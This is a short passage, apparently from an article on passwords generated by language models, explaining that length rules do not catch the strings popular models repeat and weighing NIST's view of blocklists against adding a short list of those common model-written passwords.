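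These rules do not stop model-written passwords. Claude Opus 4.6's most common password has 16 characters, so it would meet the length requirement. Websites must also limit failed attempts and check new passwords against a blocklist of common or stolen ones. They could usefully add the few strings that popular models repeat most often. NIST warns that very long blocklists add little, because limits on attempts already stop most online guessing. A short list of those strings would avoid that objection, but it would need an update with each new model. If an attacker stole the website's password file, the list would also not protect the many passwords that only resemble the ones on it.
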